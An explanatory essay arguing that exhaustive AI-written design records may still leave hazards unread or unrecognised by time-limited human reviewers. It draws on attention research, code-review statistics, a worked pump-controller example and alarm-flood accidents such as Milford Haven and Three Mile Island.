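# Can exhaustive AI-written design documentation help human reviewers find hazards?

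## Why might complete documentation fail to reveal a hazard?

Engineers who design a pump, an aircraft or a computer program also produce documents that describe it. A design decision is any choice that someone makes while building a system, such as a limit, a component, a default setting or an omitted check. The design record is all the documents that state those decisions and the reasons for them. In many industries, an authority must certify a design, or formally approve it, before anyone may use it, and the authority's staff base their decision largely on the documents. Reviewers, who may work inside or outside the company, judge from the design record whether a system is safe enough to approve. They look mainly for hazards, which are properties of a system that can lead to serious harm under some conditions.

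People document design decisions badly. For software, *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons: documenting a decision takes a lot of manual effort, the tools are poor, the writing interrupts design work, and architects are unsure which parts of their knowledge to document. People also make some decisions without realizing it. Inexperienced engineers often pick a technology because they have used it before, and *GADR* (2026) describes such choices as implicit even to those taking part in the discussion. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, calls the lost reasoning behind a piece of code its "Decision Shadow". He writes that teams sometimes document large architectural choices, but that small ones, such as how a function handles errors, are far more numerous and go unrecorded most often.

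A hazard can remain in one of those gaps for years. It is then a hidden hazardous feature, meaning a hazard that the people who test, approve or operate the system do not know about. Because the definition depends on what those people know, a hazard can be hidden even when the design record states it.

### The case for writing everything down

Willison defines an AI agent on his weblog as a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Such an agent can design things and write about its designs with almost no extra effort and without getting bored.

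*Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (Osmani, 2024) describes a simple version of the idea. The developer adds a file to the project and instructs the AI to log there what it did, why and how. Osmani thinks an AI might also capture alternatives that a person coding in a hurry would overlook, though he leaves open whether it does. He wants the log to cover only significant changes, and tells readers to think of it "less as a comprehensive log" than as a set of notes.

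Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, notes that a request to a language model leaves most questions open, so the model settles them without reporting it. In his main example, a developer asks for a login system, and the model returns fewer than a dozen lines of code containing five decisions that nobody asked for. One is to protect passwords with MD5, which is far too weak for that purpose. Wu's tool lists each decision with its rationale, the realistic alternatives, a severity rating and the lines of code it governs, which takes about one further call to the model. Wu says that such routine decisions are too numerous for people to record by hand. His benchmark of 180 small programming tasks, each about 11 lines of code, contains an average of 3.8 of them per task.

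*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes a workflow in which "[n]obody writes documentation" because a program creates it. When an engineer and an agent finish a change, the program stores their entire session beside the code, including the alternatives they discussed and the moment when the engineer interrupted to correct the agent.

Here, exhaustive documentation means a design record that includes every decision, however minor. None of these proposals quite meets that standard, but they make it easy to imagine, and there is a serious argument for it. A human team can forget why it chose a limit, fail to notice that a default was a choice, or lose the only engineer who knew. An AI designer that logged every choice, reason and rejected alternative would leave no such gaps, and anyone could look up how the system behaves and why. It seems to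 follow that AI-designed systems should surprise people less than human-designed ones.

Documentation can miss a hazard simply because it is inaccurate or incomplete. When Wu required each extracted entry to name the same decision as his reference list, the best combination of open models scored 0.66, where 1 means that the models found every decision and invented none. One invented entry stated that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Stetsenko's format has a line for whatever the author did not test, but authors can fill it only with the omissions they thought of, so the record may still be incomplete.

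Even if an AI's documentation is accurate, complete and written in good faith, its volume alone might leave reviewers unaware of a hazard. This is harder for a sceptic to show than that the AI makes things up, forgets things or deceives its reviewers, but an optimist can reply that a better or more honest model would fix those problems. If volume alone can leave reviewers unaware of a hazard, better writers of the same kind of record will not prevent it.

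### From a sentence in the record to a prevented accident

A design record prevents accidents only by way of the people who use it. For a recorded hazard to do no harm, four things have to happen:

1. The designer writes the hazard down.
2. A reviewer reads the passage.
3. The reviewer recognises the danger in it.
4. Someone acts, by changing the design, restricting its use or refusing approval.

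Every one of these steps must succeed to prevent the accident, so the chance of preventing it is the product of the chances at each step. Exhaustive documentation guarantees only the writing step, and even then the hazard itself may not be written down. The record contains every decision, but a hazard is a property of the finished system and may result from several decisions together without any entry naming it.

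Someone who has run their eyes over a paragraph may not have taken any of the steps involved in paying attention to it. The political scientist Karl Deutsch described these steps in a 1971 panel discussion, which Caulfield (2018) summarises in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. On Deutsch's account, a person must first recognise roughly what deserves notice, such as something unfamiliar or out of place. They must then keep track of it, interpret it by asking what it resembles, decide on a response, carry the response out and learn from the result.

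Suppose an AI agent designs the controller for a pump that sends petrol through a three-kilometre pipeline to a storage tank, and the software has 10,000 lines. At the rate in Wu's benchmark, the agent would record about 3,500 decisions, though this is only a rough estimate because the benchmark's tasks were short exercises.

The first case is the *unrecorded* hazard. Suppose a human team had built the controller with a standard software component that restores the last active command after a power cut. The engineers never noticed that this was a choice, and no document mentions it. One day the power fails, and a mechanic opens the pump to look for the fault. The power returns and the pump starts with the mechanic's hand inside. Exhaustive documentation deals with the recording problem here, because the AI agent's record has an entry for what happens after a power cut, and a reviewer can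 find it.

The same record contains an *unread* hazard. According to entry 2,140, the controller keeps using the last valid reading if the tank's level gauge stops responding. Any pump engineer who read this would object, because if the gauge fails while the tank is half full, the pump will run until petrol overflows. But the reviewers had only three weeks, so they read the summary, the chapters on the motor and the emergency stop, and a sample of the remaining entries that did not include this one.

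Entry 310 contains an *unrecognised* hazard. According to the entry, the controller shuts the inlet valve within half a second when the tank is full, to prevent an overflow. A reviewer reads the entry carefully and approves it, because closing the valve fast sounds cautious and the stated reason is true. However, stopping three kilometres of moving petrol that abruptly causes a pressure surge that may split the pipe. The pipeline's length is also in the record, but in a different document. Only someone who combines the two facts and knows about pressure surges would see the danger.

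Each of these failures needs a different remedy. More writing helps with unrecorded hazards. For unread hazards, reviewers need more time, more colleagues or some form of triage, which means sorting the material by importance so that they spend their limited time on the most important parts. For unrecognised hazards, they need different knowledge, or a document that describes the valve and the pipeline on the same page. Writing everything down therefore ensures that a hazard is recorded, but it may still go unread or unrecognised. It could even make those two failures more common, because each harmless entry that reviewers read leaves less of their three weeks for entry 2,140. Whether this happens in practice, and how often, is an empirical question.

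(There is also the hazard that a reviewer recognises and nobody fixes. It can kill people just as surely, but it is not hidden, and the cure for it lies in the authority of reviewers and the incentives of managers.)

### Simon's argument about attention

The general form of this doubt is much older than AI-written documentation. Simon (1971) argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. In Simon's phrase, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people who have plenty to read must choose carefully what to spend their time on.

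Two further points of Simon's bear directly on the pump controller. The first, in a passage that Conversable Economist (2015) reprints, is that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Simon invited his friends to work out what their daily newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The case for exhaustive documentation rests on the fall in the cost of writing. Stetsenko answers the complaint that his own format creates extra work by saying that "the overhead is review, not authoring". He means this as reassurance, but by Simon's accounting review was already the larger cost.

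Simon also told a story, quoted by Caulfield, about a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind in printing incoming dispatches during busy periods. The office replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who had to read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume.

Simon's other point is that a device or department that processes information reduces the load on other people's attention only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. In the same passage, reproduced in Little's *Information and Attention*, he says that designers usually start from what a system will supply, when they should ask how much it will allow others not to see. The AI agent in the example does poorly on this test, because it takes in a brief of a few pages and puts out 3,500 entries. It can't improve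 by condensing them, because a record that leaves something out is no longer exhaustive. Osmani (2026) makes a related point in *Comprehension Debt*, that a specification detailed enough to describe a program fully is more or less the program itself, in a language that no machine can run.

Martin Shubik, an economist on the same panel, doubted that full and detailed accounts protect the ordinary stockholder, since it is easy to swindle people with details and footnotes they do not understand. Even if the accounts are written in good faith, the stockholder still has to understand the footnotes.

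Simon also gives defenders of exhaustive documentation some support. He named two ways a system can save attention. It can filter information into something shorter, or it can receive and store information that people would otherwise have to take in themselves. A complete record that people consult only when they have a question does the second rather well. In the example from *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, a colleague asks days later whether the system should retry failed messages at fixed intervals, and a search returns the few exchanges that settled the matter instead of the whole history.

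Searching the documentation works for reviewers who know what to ask. A reviewer with a good checklist would ask what the controller does when the level gauge fails, and would find entry 2,140 within seconds. The problem with the valve is harder to find because the reviewer has already read entry 310 and agreed with it, so they have no reason to search for the length of the pipe.

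## How much can AI write, and how much can people review?

The reviewers in the pump example had three weeks for 3,500 entries, but both figures were made up. There are real figures for how fast AI systems write and how fast people review, though few studies measure both together.

### How fast AI writes

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University describe telling groups of commercially available AI agents to make progress in a research field and not to stop. The researchers named the field, supplied literature and computing tools, and offered no scientific ideas. Subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, most of them in optimization theory, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The drafts alone fill 1,699 pages.

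The researchers estimate that a full review would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days for each of the 53 items. They have not yet done this work, and they think their guess is more likely too low than too high. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so the remaining items do not seem bad enough for a reviewer to dismiss at a glance.

They also cite a far larger run. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The run used about 130 billion output tokens (a token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of a word), or roughly 100 billion words. Most of that is working text, such as attempts and intermediate reasoning, rather than documentation. The report on the proof is 166 pages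 long. Nobody would give a reviewer all the working text, but requiring the documentation to include every choice and every rejected alternative would add a good deal of it.

Drug companies produce something closer to a design record. Before a company may test a new drug in people, it must submit written summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AutoIND, a program that drafts these summaries from the original study reports. The test used two applications that the drug company Takeda had written by hand and the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The study reports came to 18,870 pages for one drug and 11,425 for the other, and AutoIND drafted the summaries in 3.7 hours and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers at Takeda estimated that each set had taken about 100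 hours by hand, so drafting time fell by about 97%.

The AI drafts contained three to five times as many words as documents by expert writers. A regulatory writer scored every section above 89% for factual correctness. The drafts scored lowest on emphasis, or how well they highlighted the critical findings on safety and efficacy. The toxicology summaries, which cover the harm that a drug does to animals, scored 6.7% on emphasis for one drug and 37% for the other. The drafts described laboratory methods at length, down to the recipes for buffer solutions, and gave the results much less space, so a reader would have had trouble finding the most important content.

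This is thin evidence. The study covers two applications from one company, a single assessor scored the drafts, and nobody timed the manual writing. Four of the eight authors work for and own shares in Weave, which makes AutoIND, and three of the others own shares in Takeda. AutoIND used a 2024 language model, and newer models may write more tersely.

The drafts also had gaps despite their length, so an exhaustive version would have been even longer. About a third of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design, and all of them omitted a mandatory analysis of the doses prepared for the animals. Eser and colleagues had listed this omission as an example of a critical regulatory error, yet they reported finding no critical errors.

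Now that writing takes little effort, reviewers also lose a clue they used to rely on. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026), an opinion paper about academic peer review, argues that reviewers took a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This was harmless when writing well took a lot of effort, but they can't do it any more because "length is now free". The same applies to design records. A human team that wrote four careful pages about a failed level gauge had probably worried about the gauge, but an AI agent may write just as much, equally carefully, about the colour of a warning label.

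### How fast people review

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. People can scan a text faster than they can read it, but Brysbaert found no evidence of any other "reading gears". A reviewer short of time therefore probably starts to scan instead of reading everything a little faster.

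Reviewing a document takes longer than reading it. At 500 words a page, one person could read the 1,699 pages from Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents in about 60 hours. The two researchers estimate that reviewing the whole body of work, part of which exists only as notes, would take nearly 1,300 hours, which implies that most of a reviewer's time goes into judging whether the claims are correct, new and useful. The 166-page report on the Navier–Stokes proof would take perhaps six hours to read, but mathematicians had not finished reviewing it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month.

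Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers whose procedure included reviewing their own designs and code. Review speed affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

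That pace allows 18 seconds for each line. Even so, the reviewers missed more than a third of the design defects in programs they had written themselves. At the same pace, one reviewer would need 50 hours to review the pump controller's 10,000 lines of code, not including the time to read the design record.

Trade sources give similar advice. A case study at CMCrossroads, apparently from a company that sells review tools, recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, at a pace below 500 lines an hour. Conley quotes a study in which reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Raw comparisons like these may instead reflect reviewers speeding up when the code is simple and there is little to find. Kemerer and Paulk's controls make their result harder to explain that way.

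### What happens to review when output grows

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to test whether AI developers understand their own work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, they used data from the public projects of 224 organisations to examine whether reviewers of open-source AI software have kept up. In such projects, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and others can comment on particular lines before the project accepts it.

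In the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.44 per thousand on changes with traces of AI authorship and 1.82 on changes without them. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 submitted lines a quarter to about 17,700. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing three months of that contributor's code would have taken 31 hours before and would take 89 now.

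In Bodkin and colleagues' monthly data, the average reviewed change in early 2024 had about 370 lines and drew about 1.5 comments. In June 2026, changes without AI traces averaged about 600 lines and those with AI traces about 770, and both kinds drew about 1.1 comments per change. Comments per line have therefore fallen mainly because changes are longer, although reviewers also comment a little less on each change. This is consistent with reviewers giving each change a fairly fixed amount of attention, whatever its size.

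Most changes still get some human review. The share reviewed stayed near 80% for changes without AI traces and was typically about eight points lower for changes with them, but this gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by their number of contributors. People review a much smaller share of the changes from 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", each of which had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. In June 2026, people reviewed 20% of the accepted changes from these accounts, down from about half in early 2024, but the share was still 44% in projects that were active throughout the study. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone, so the figures do not establish how many of them use AI.

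Comments are an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer may read closely, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. The line counts also include program-generated files that nobody needs to read. Bodkin and colleagues can detect only some uses of AI, so the changes "without AI traces" surely include some AI-written ones. The fall suggests that people look less closely at each line, but it doesn't prove that they miss more.

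Evidence from inside a company looks more reassuring at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 at the start of 2025. The share of changes the firm accepted (the merge rate) fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (the revert rate) stayed flat.

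Meanwhile, the number of changes at the firm tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end of the period, automated reviewers covered 84% of changes. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, and reviewers handled the extra changes by approving about twice as many as before without comment. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the same in research, because people can now sign off far more work than they have read, and "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review".

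An optimist can fairly reply that output doubled, human review shrank and nothing broke. Perhaps much of the lost review had achieved little, or the automated reviewers replaced it well enough. If reviewers had started approving code that plainly did not work, developers would have undone more of it within days. He et al. also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. They reasonably interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

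We can't tell from this evidence whether hazards got through. More lenient reviewers would raise the merge rate, and a revert happens only when someone has noticed a fault. Code that keeps a pump running when its level gauge fails would not be reverted until the gauge failed, which might take years. He and colleagues say that their measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

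### Multiplying the four steps

None of these studies measures how often a reviewer catches a hazard that someone has written down. Still, the four steps from a sentence in the record to a prevented accident make it possible to work out when a longer record helps and when it does harm:

**chance of prevention = written × read × recognised × acted on**

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if all the steps before it have succeeded. "Recognised", for example, is the chance that a reviewer sees the danger in a passage they have read. All the figures in the table are invented. The last factor is 1 throughout, which means someone always acts on a hazard once a reviewer has recognised it.

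| Design record | Written | Read | Recognised | Acted on | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12% |
| AI record, ten times longer | 1 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Same AI record, with triage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 45% |

In the first row, the human team writes down 40% of its system's hazards, and the reviewers have time to read 60% of the record. In the second row, the AI agent writes down every hazard and explains each so clearly that a reviewer who reads the passage nearly always recognizes the danger. But the AI's record is ten times longer and the reviewers have the same amount of time, so they read only 6% of it, and it prevents fewer than half as many accidents as the human team's record. In the third row, some method of triage directs a reviewer to the hazardous passage half the time, and the AI's record prevents almost four times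 as many accidents as the human team's.

The second row depends on the length of the AI's record. Writing everything down multiplies the first factor by 2.5 (from 0.4 to 1), and clearer explanations multiply the third by 1.8 (from 0.5 to 0.9). Together these gains amount to a factor of 4.5, so the AI's record does better than the human one as long as it is less than 4.5 times as long. The gains are limited because no chance can exceed 1, so if the reviewers' time is fixed, a record that keeps growing must eventually do worse than a short, incomplete one.

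If the company hired ten times as many reviewers, they could again read 60% of the record, and the chance of prevention would rise to 54%, the highest figure of all. The weakness in the second row is thus a shortage of reading time, which the company could in principle fix by spending more on reviewers. However, the firm that He and colleagues studied tripled its output with only 50% more reviewers.

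The figure of 0.9 for recognition is optimistic, since the reviewer who approved the fast inlet valve did so despite finding the entry perfectly clear. If recognition stays at 0.5, the AI record does better than the human one only while it is less than 2.5 times as long, and triage gives 25% instead of 45%, which is still twice the human figure. With the original figures, triage needs to bring the hazardous passage to a reviewer only 13% of the time to match the human record.

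The table is also based on the assumption that a hazardous passage is as likely to be read as any other. A team of people would probably do better, because they tend to write most about whatever worries them, and so do some triage as they write. But the hazards missing from their record are likely to be the ones that never worried them.

### Twenty thousand decisions

Suppose an AI agent designs something much larger than a pump controller and records 20,000 decisions in 500 words each, for a total of 10 million words. At 238 words a minute, one person would need about 700 hours to read the record once, and six reviewers could split it and finish in three weeks. Even if judging the entries takes five times as long as reading them, the work comes to 3,500 hours, or a little less than two years for one full-time employee. That is expensive, but a large engineering project could pay for it.

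This works for hazards that a single entry describes, like the one about the level gauge, but the danger of the fast valve came from the combination of two entries that were each reasonable on their own.

A record of *n* decisions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20,000 decisions form about 200 million pairs. Checking each pair for ten seconds would take one person about 280 years of full-time work. Doubling the length of the record doubles the reading but quadruples the number of pairs. There are also about 1.3 trillion sets of three decisions, and some hazards arise only when three decisions combine.

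The remedies that work for length help much less with hazards that arise from combinations of entries. If six reviewers divide the record at random, each reads 3,333 entries, and the same person reads both entries in a given pair only about one time in six. Otherwise, one reviewer reads about the valve, another reads about the pipeline, and both are right to approve what they have read. Adding reviewers gives each person less to read but makes such splits more common.

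Reading a random sample is even worse. If reviewers read 6% of the entries, the chance that they read both entries in a given pair is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%. Triage can fail here too, because a person or an AI judging entries one at a time may well rank both of these near the bottom.

These pairs come from the decisions, not from documenting them exhaustively. A human team that made the same 20,000 decisions would have built the same combinations into its system but recorded fewer of them. If the team had a 40% chance of recording each decision, its record would contain both halves of a dangerous pair only 16% of the time, while the AI's record always contains both. The AI's record therefore helps an investigator after an accident, and any reviewer who already suspects that valves and long pipes are dangerous together.

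Most of the 200 million pairs consist of unrelated decisions, so no sensible reviewer would check them all. Engineers divide systems into components partly so that people can think about one at a time. If the 20,000 decisions belong to 200 components with 100 decisions each, there are about a million pairs within components, which would take one person about 2,750 hours to check at ten seconds each. That is close to the time needed to review the entries individually, so good structure can reduce the problem to a size people can handle.

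The saving depends on the components affecting one another only in ways their descriptions mention. An inlet valve's description would normally cover the commands it accepts, the signals it returns and how fast it closes. Its designer could list all of this accurately without mentioning a pressure surge, because the surge happens in the pipe, which has its own description and quite possibly its own reviewer.

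## What do alarm floods show about too much accurate information?

Control-room operators face the same problem as reviewers, but with much less time. They watch screens that show the state of a plant, and an alarm lights up or sounds whenever a measurement passes a limit. When a plant goes badly wrong, hundreds of measurements may pass their limits within minutes, causing an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Investigators have examined several accidents in which this happened. Researchers have also varied the number of alarms in experiments and measured what operators did. These experiments give more direct evidence about the effect of volume than the counts of comments in code review.

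### The explosion at Milford Haven

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm hit the Welsh refinery, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down the burning unit and, during the morning, all the units it supplied except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

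The storm had disturbed the cracker too. An outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off gas it can't use.

A knock-out drum stood before the flare to catch stray liquid so that only gas travelled on. According to Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, the refinery had years earlier changed the drum's automatic system, which pumped liquid out quickly, to a slow one that recycled the liquid and so wasted less material. HSE found that nobody had assessed the possible consequences of this change. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that was meant for gas and had been weakened by corrosion. About five hours after the trouble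 began, the pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people. Marsh attributes the lack of deaths to the small number of people on site on a Sunday afternoon.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says that alarms came more than once every two or three seconds in the hours after the lightning strike. It also gives the commonly quoted figure that the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, which is one every 2.4 seconds. In the hours after the strike, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in the knock-out drum.

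The operators therefore had false information about the valve and far too much information about everything else. Accounts of the accident criticise the alarms for their number and poor prioritisation, but don't suggest that many of them were wrong. A refinery in that much trouble has hundreds of measurements outside their limits. The false valve signal is like an error in a design record, which better documentation could correct. Only the flood of accurate alarms is evidence of how volume alone affects people.

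It is hard to say how much the alarm flood contributed. Marsh lists it alongside the faulty valve, the altered drum and the corroded pipe, and HSE adds that staff tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have spotted the rising liquid in time, or they might have gone on trusting the valve signal.

Marsh recommends that control screens give an overview of the process that includes its mass balance, a comparison of the material entering each part with the material leaving it. This would have helped even with the valve signal still wrong, because an operator could have seen that liquid was going into the vessel and not coming out.

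### Three Mile Island

Alarm floods were a known problem long before Milford Haven. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the reactor core suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell far behind and at one point jammed.

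Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognised at the design stage that too many alarms would be a danger, but the President's Commission found that the firm never resolved the problem. In terms of the four steps, the hazard was recognised but nobody acted on it.

Another detail of the control room matters more for design records, because it involves accurate information that misled people. A light on the panel correctly indicated that the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The way the light worked was a design decision, so an exhaustive record would have included an entry such as "the light indicates that the close signal has been sent". A reviewer could easily have read that entry and made the same mistake.

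The panel also displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water. Together, the two readings meant that the water was turning into steam, but no instrument showed this directly. This is the same kind of failure as in the example of the fast inlet valve and the long pipeline, although here there were only two numbers to combine. The operators were also dealing with the alarm flood, so we can't tell whether they would have made the connection without it. The Commission criticized their training, which had left even senior operators unprepared for such a confusing situation.

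It also criticised the emergency procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system warned in a memorandum that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, and urged the company to give them clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The number of alarms was only one of several defects in the control room, whose design was itself only one of several causes of the accident.

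### Limits on the number of alarms

Engineers responded to accidents like these by setting limits on alarm rates. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives its main figures. In normal operation, an operator should receive less than one alarm every ten minutes. Two in that time are manageable, and five are probably too many. In the first ten minutes after something goes wrong, fewer than ten alarms are manageable and more than 20 are "hard to cope with". The operators at Milford Haven were receiving about 250 every ten minutes.

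ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, largely adopted the same values. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), the society wrote it partly because of the link between poor alarm management and accidents. Companies turn these limits into targets they can monitor. In a typical table from Emerson, which sells control systems, a plant should be in flood less than 1% of the time, and managers should act if this exceeds 5%.

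Many plants missed these targets. Chemical Processing cites an HSE study in which operators received an average of five alarms every ten minutes. At 95% of the consoles, the monthly peak averaged between 31 and 50. That study is old, but *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) still described floods as a significant problem despite efforts to improve alarm systems. EEMUA published a fourth edition of its guide in November 2024.

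A limit on the alarm rate doesn't determine which alarms to remove, so engineers use alarm rationalisation. They go through a plant's alarms one at a time and ask what the operator should do when each one sounds. The underlying principle, as HSE states it, is that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response, and that the operator should have enough time to respond before conditions get worse. If an alarm has no defined response, it should be removed, but the measurement behind it can stay on the screen for anyone who wants it.

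Some alarms that pass this test individually are still useless together. If a compressor stops, dozens of pressures and flows downstream will cross their limits, and the resulting alarms all indicate the same thing, that the compressor has stopped. "Smart" or state-based alarms change with the condition of the plant, so the consequences of a known shutdown don't set them off. Other researchers search plant data for alarms that tend to occur together. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work on a three-day flood for which two alarms would have been enough. Engineers can group alarms this way without deleting any information about the plant.

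### Experiments that changed the number of alarms

For a long time, nobody had tested whether EEMUA's numbers were right, so the Center for Operator Performance, an industry consortium, commissioned two experiments at Louisiana State University.

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), Uhack asked 39 student volunteers to run a simulated pipeline while alarms arrived at a rate of one, two, five, ten or 20 every ten minutes. Response times were the same at every rate up to ten, but performance dropped severely at 20. At that rate, the volunteers did better when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival. A 2015 journal version with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

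Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They coped with more alarms than the students had, and their response times differed significantly only between the rates of 25 and 30. According to Chemical Processing, they took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so the operators fell behind and a queue formed. But they answered high-priority and medium-priority alarms about as fast as at lower rates, because they spent less time on low-priority ones.

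At 26 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven would have needed about an hour to get through 275 alarms between them, but they had 11 minutes. The comparison is rough, because a refinery is more complicated than a simulated pipeline and its operators had much else to do.

These experiments don't entirely support the doubt about exhaustive documentation. Extra alarms did no measurable harm until the students ran short of time, and then performance fell sharply. If every extra piece of accurate information made the rest harder to use, the students should have slowed down a little at five alarms and a little more at ten. By analogy, a design record twice as long as necessary might do no harm if the reviewers have time to spare.

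The professionals also prioritized the important alarms when they ran short of time. This worked because the experimenters had labelled 5% of the alarms as high priority, 15% as medium and 80% as low, as the standards suggest, and in the simulation the labels were right. If a hazard had been labelled low priority, it would have been among the alarms they neglected. Without labels, an exhaustive record doesn't show reviewers what to prioritize when they can't read everything.

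The effect of the display is less clear. Grouping alarms by priority made no significant difference to the professionals, although 80% of them preferred it. But Buddaraju compared the two displays only at 20 and 25 alarms every ten minutes. At 30, where help would have been most useful, he used only the grouped display. The professionals also saw few high-priority alarms. They received one or two at 30 alarms every ten minutes, while the students had received three at 10 alarms every ten minutes.

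A later experiment came closer to the situation at Milford Haven. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* acknowledges that alarm management had until then been supported by "faith rather than proven results". Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant worked through emergencies on a realistic simulator. In each emergency, a compressor failed and the operators had to isolate the plant. One valve they tried to close stayed open, but the display showed it as closed. They had to discover this while dealing with the compressor. Some runs produced about 250 alarms, while in others smart alarms reduced the number to about five. In half of the runs, an automatic program also cut the control actions the operators had to take from about 120 to eight.

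Operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms than with 250. The researchers measured performance by how much gas the plant burned off between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve, and that amount was about the same in both cases. The automatic program did reduce it. Removing 245 true alarms apparently made the emergency less exhausting but didn't help operators find the false reading much sooner.

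Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) are more positive in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, the academic account of the experiment. They report that alarm management significantly affected workload and performance. However, their statistical test combined the two measures, so a large effect on workload could account for much of the result. When they list the benefits of smart alarms separately, they mention only lower workload.

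With only eleven operators, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, though not which one, so they were like a reviewer who already knows what kind of problem to look for. At Milford Haven, nobody had told the operators to look for a faulty valve. An alarm flood may do most of its damage by keeping people too busy to become suspicious, and this experiment couldn't have measured that.

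### False alarms do a different kind of harm

People often discuss alarm floods together with alarm fatigue, which is best known from hospitals. Suppose a heart monitor sounds 100 times during a nurse's shift, and 95 of those alarms come from loose sensors or patients turning over in bed. The nurse may have time to answer all 100. But she learns that an alarm rarely signals an emergency, so she walks instead of running, or turns the volume down, and one of the five real emergencies waits too long.

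An operator in a flood of true alarms may believe every one of them and still fail, because there isn't time to deal with them all. A second operator would halve the load. If a hospital's nurses have learned to distrust its alarms, adding another nurse wouldn't help, because that nurse would soon learn to distrust them too. The hospital needs better sensors or less sensitive limits. Industrial plants have a similar problem with "chattering" alarms, which go on and off as a measurement fluctuates normally around its limit. Engineers can stop most of the chatter with a short delay.

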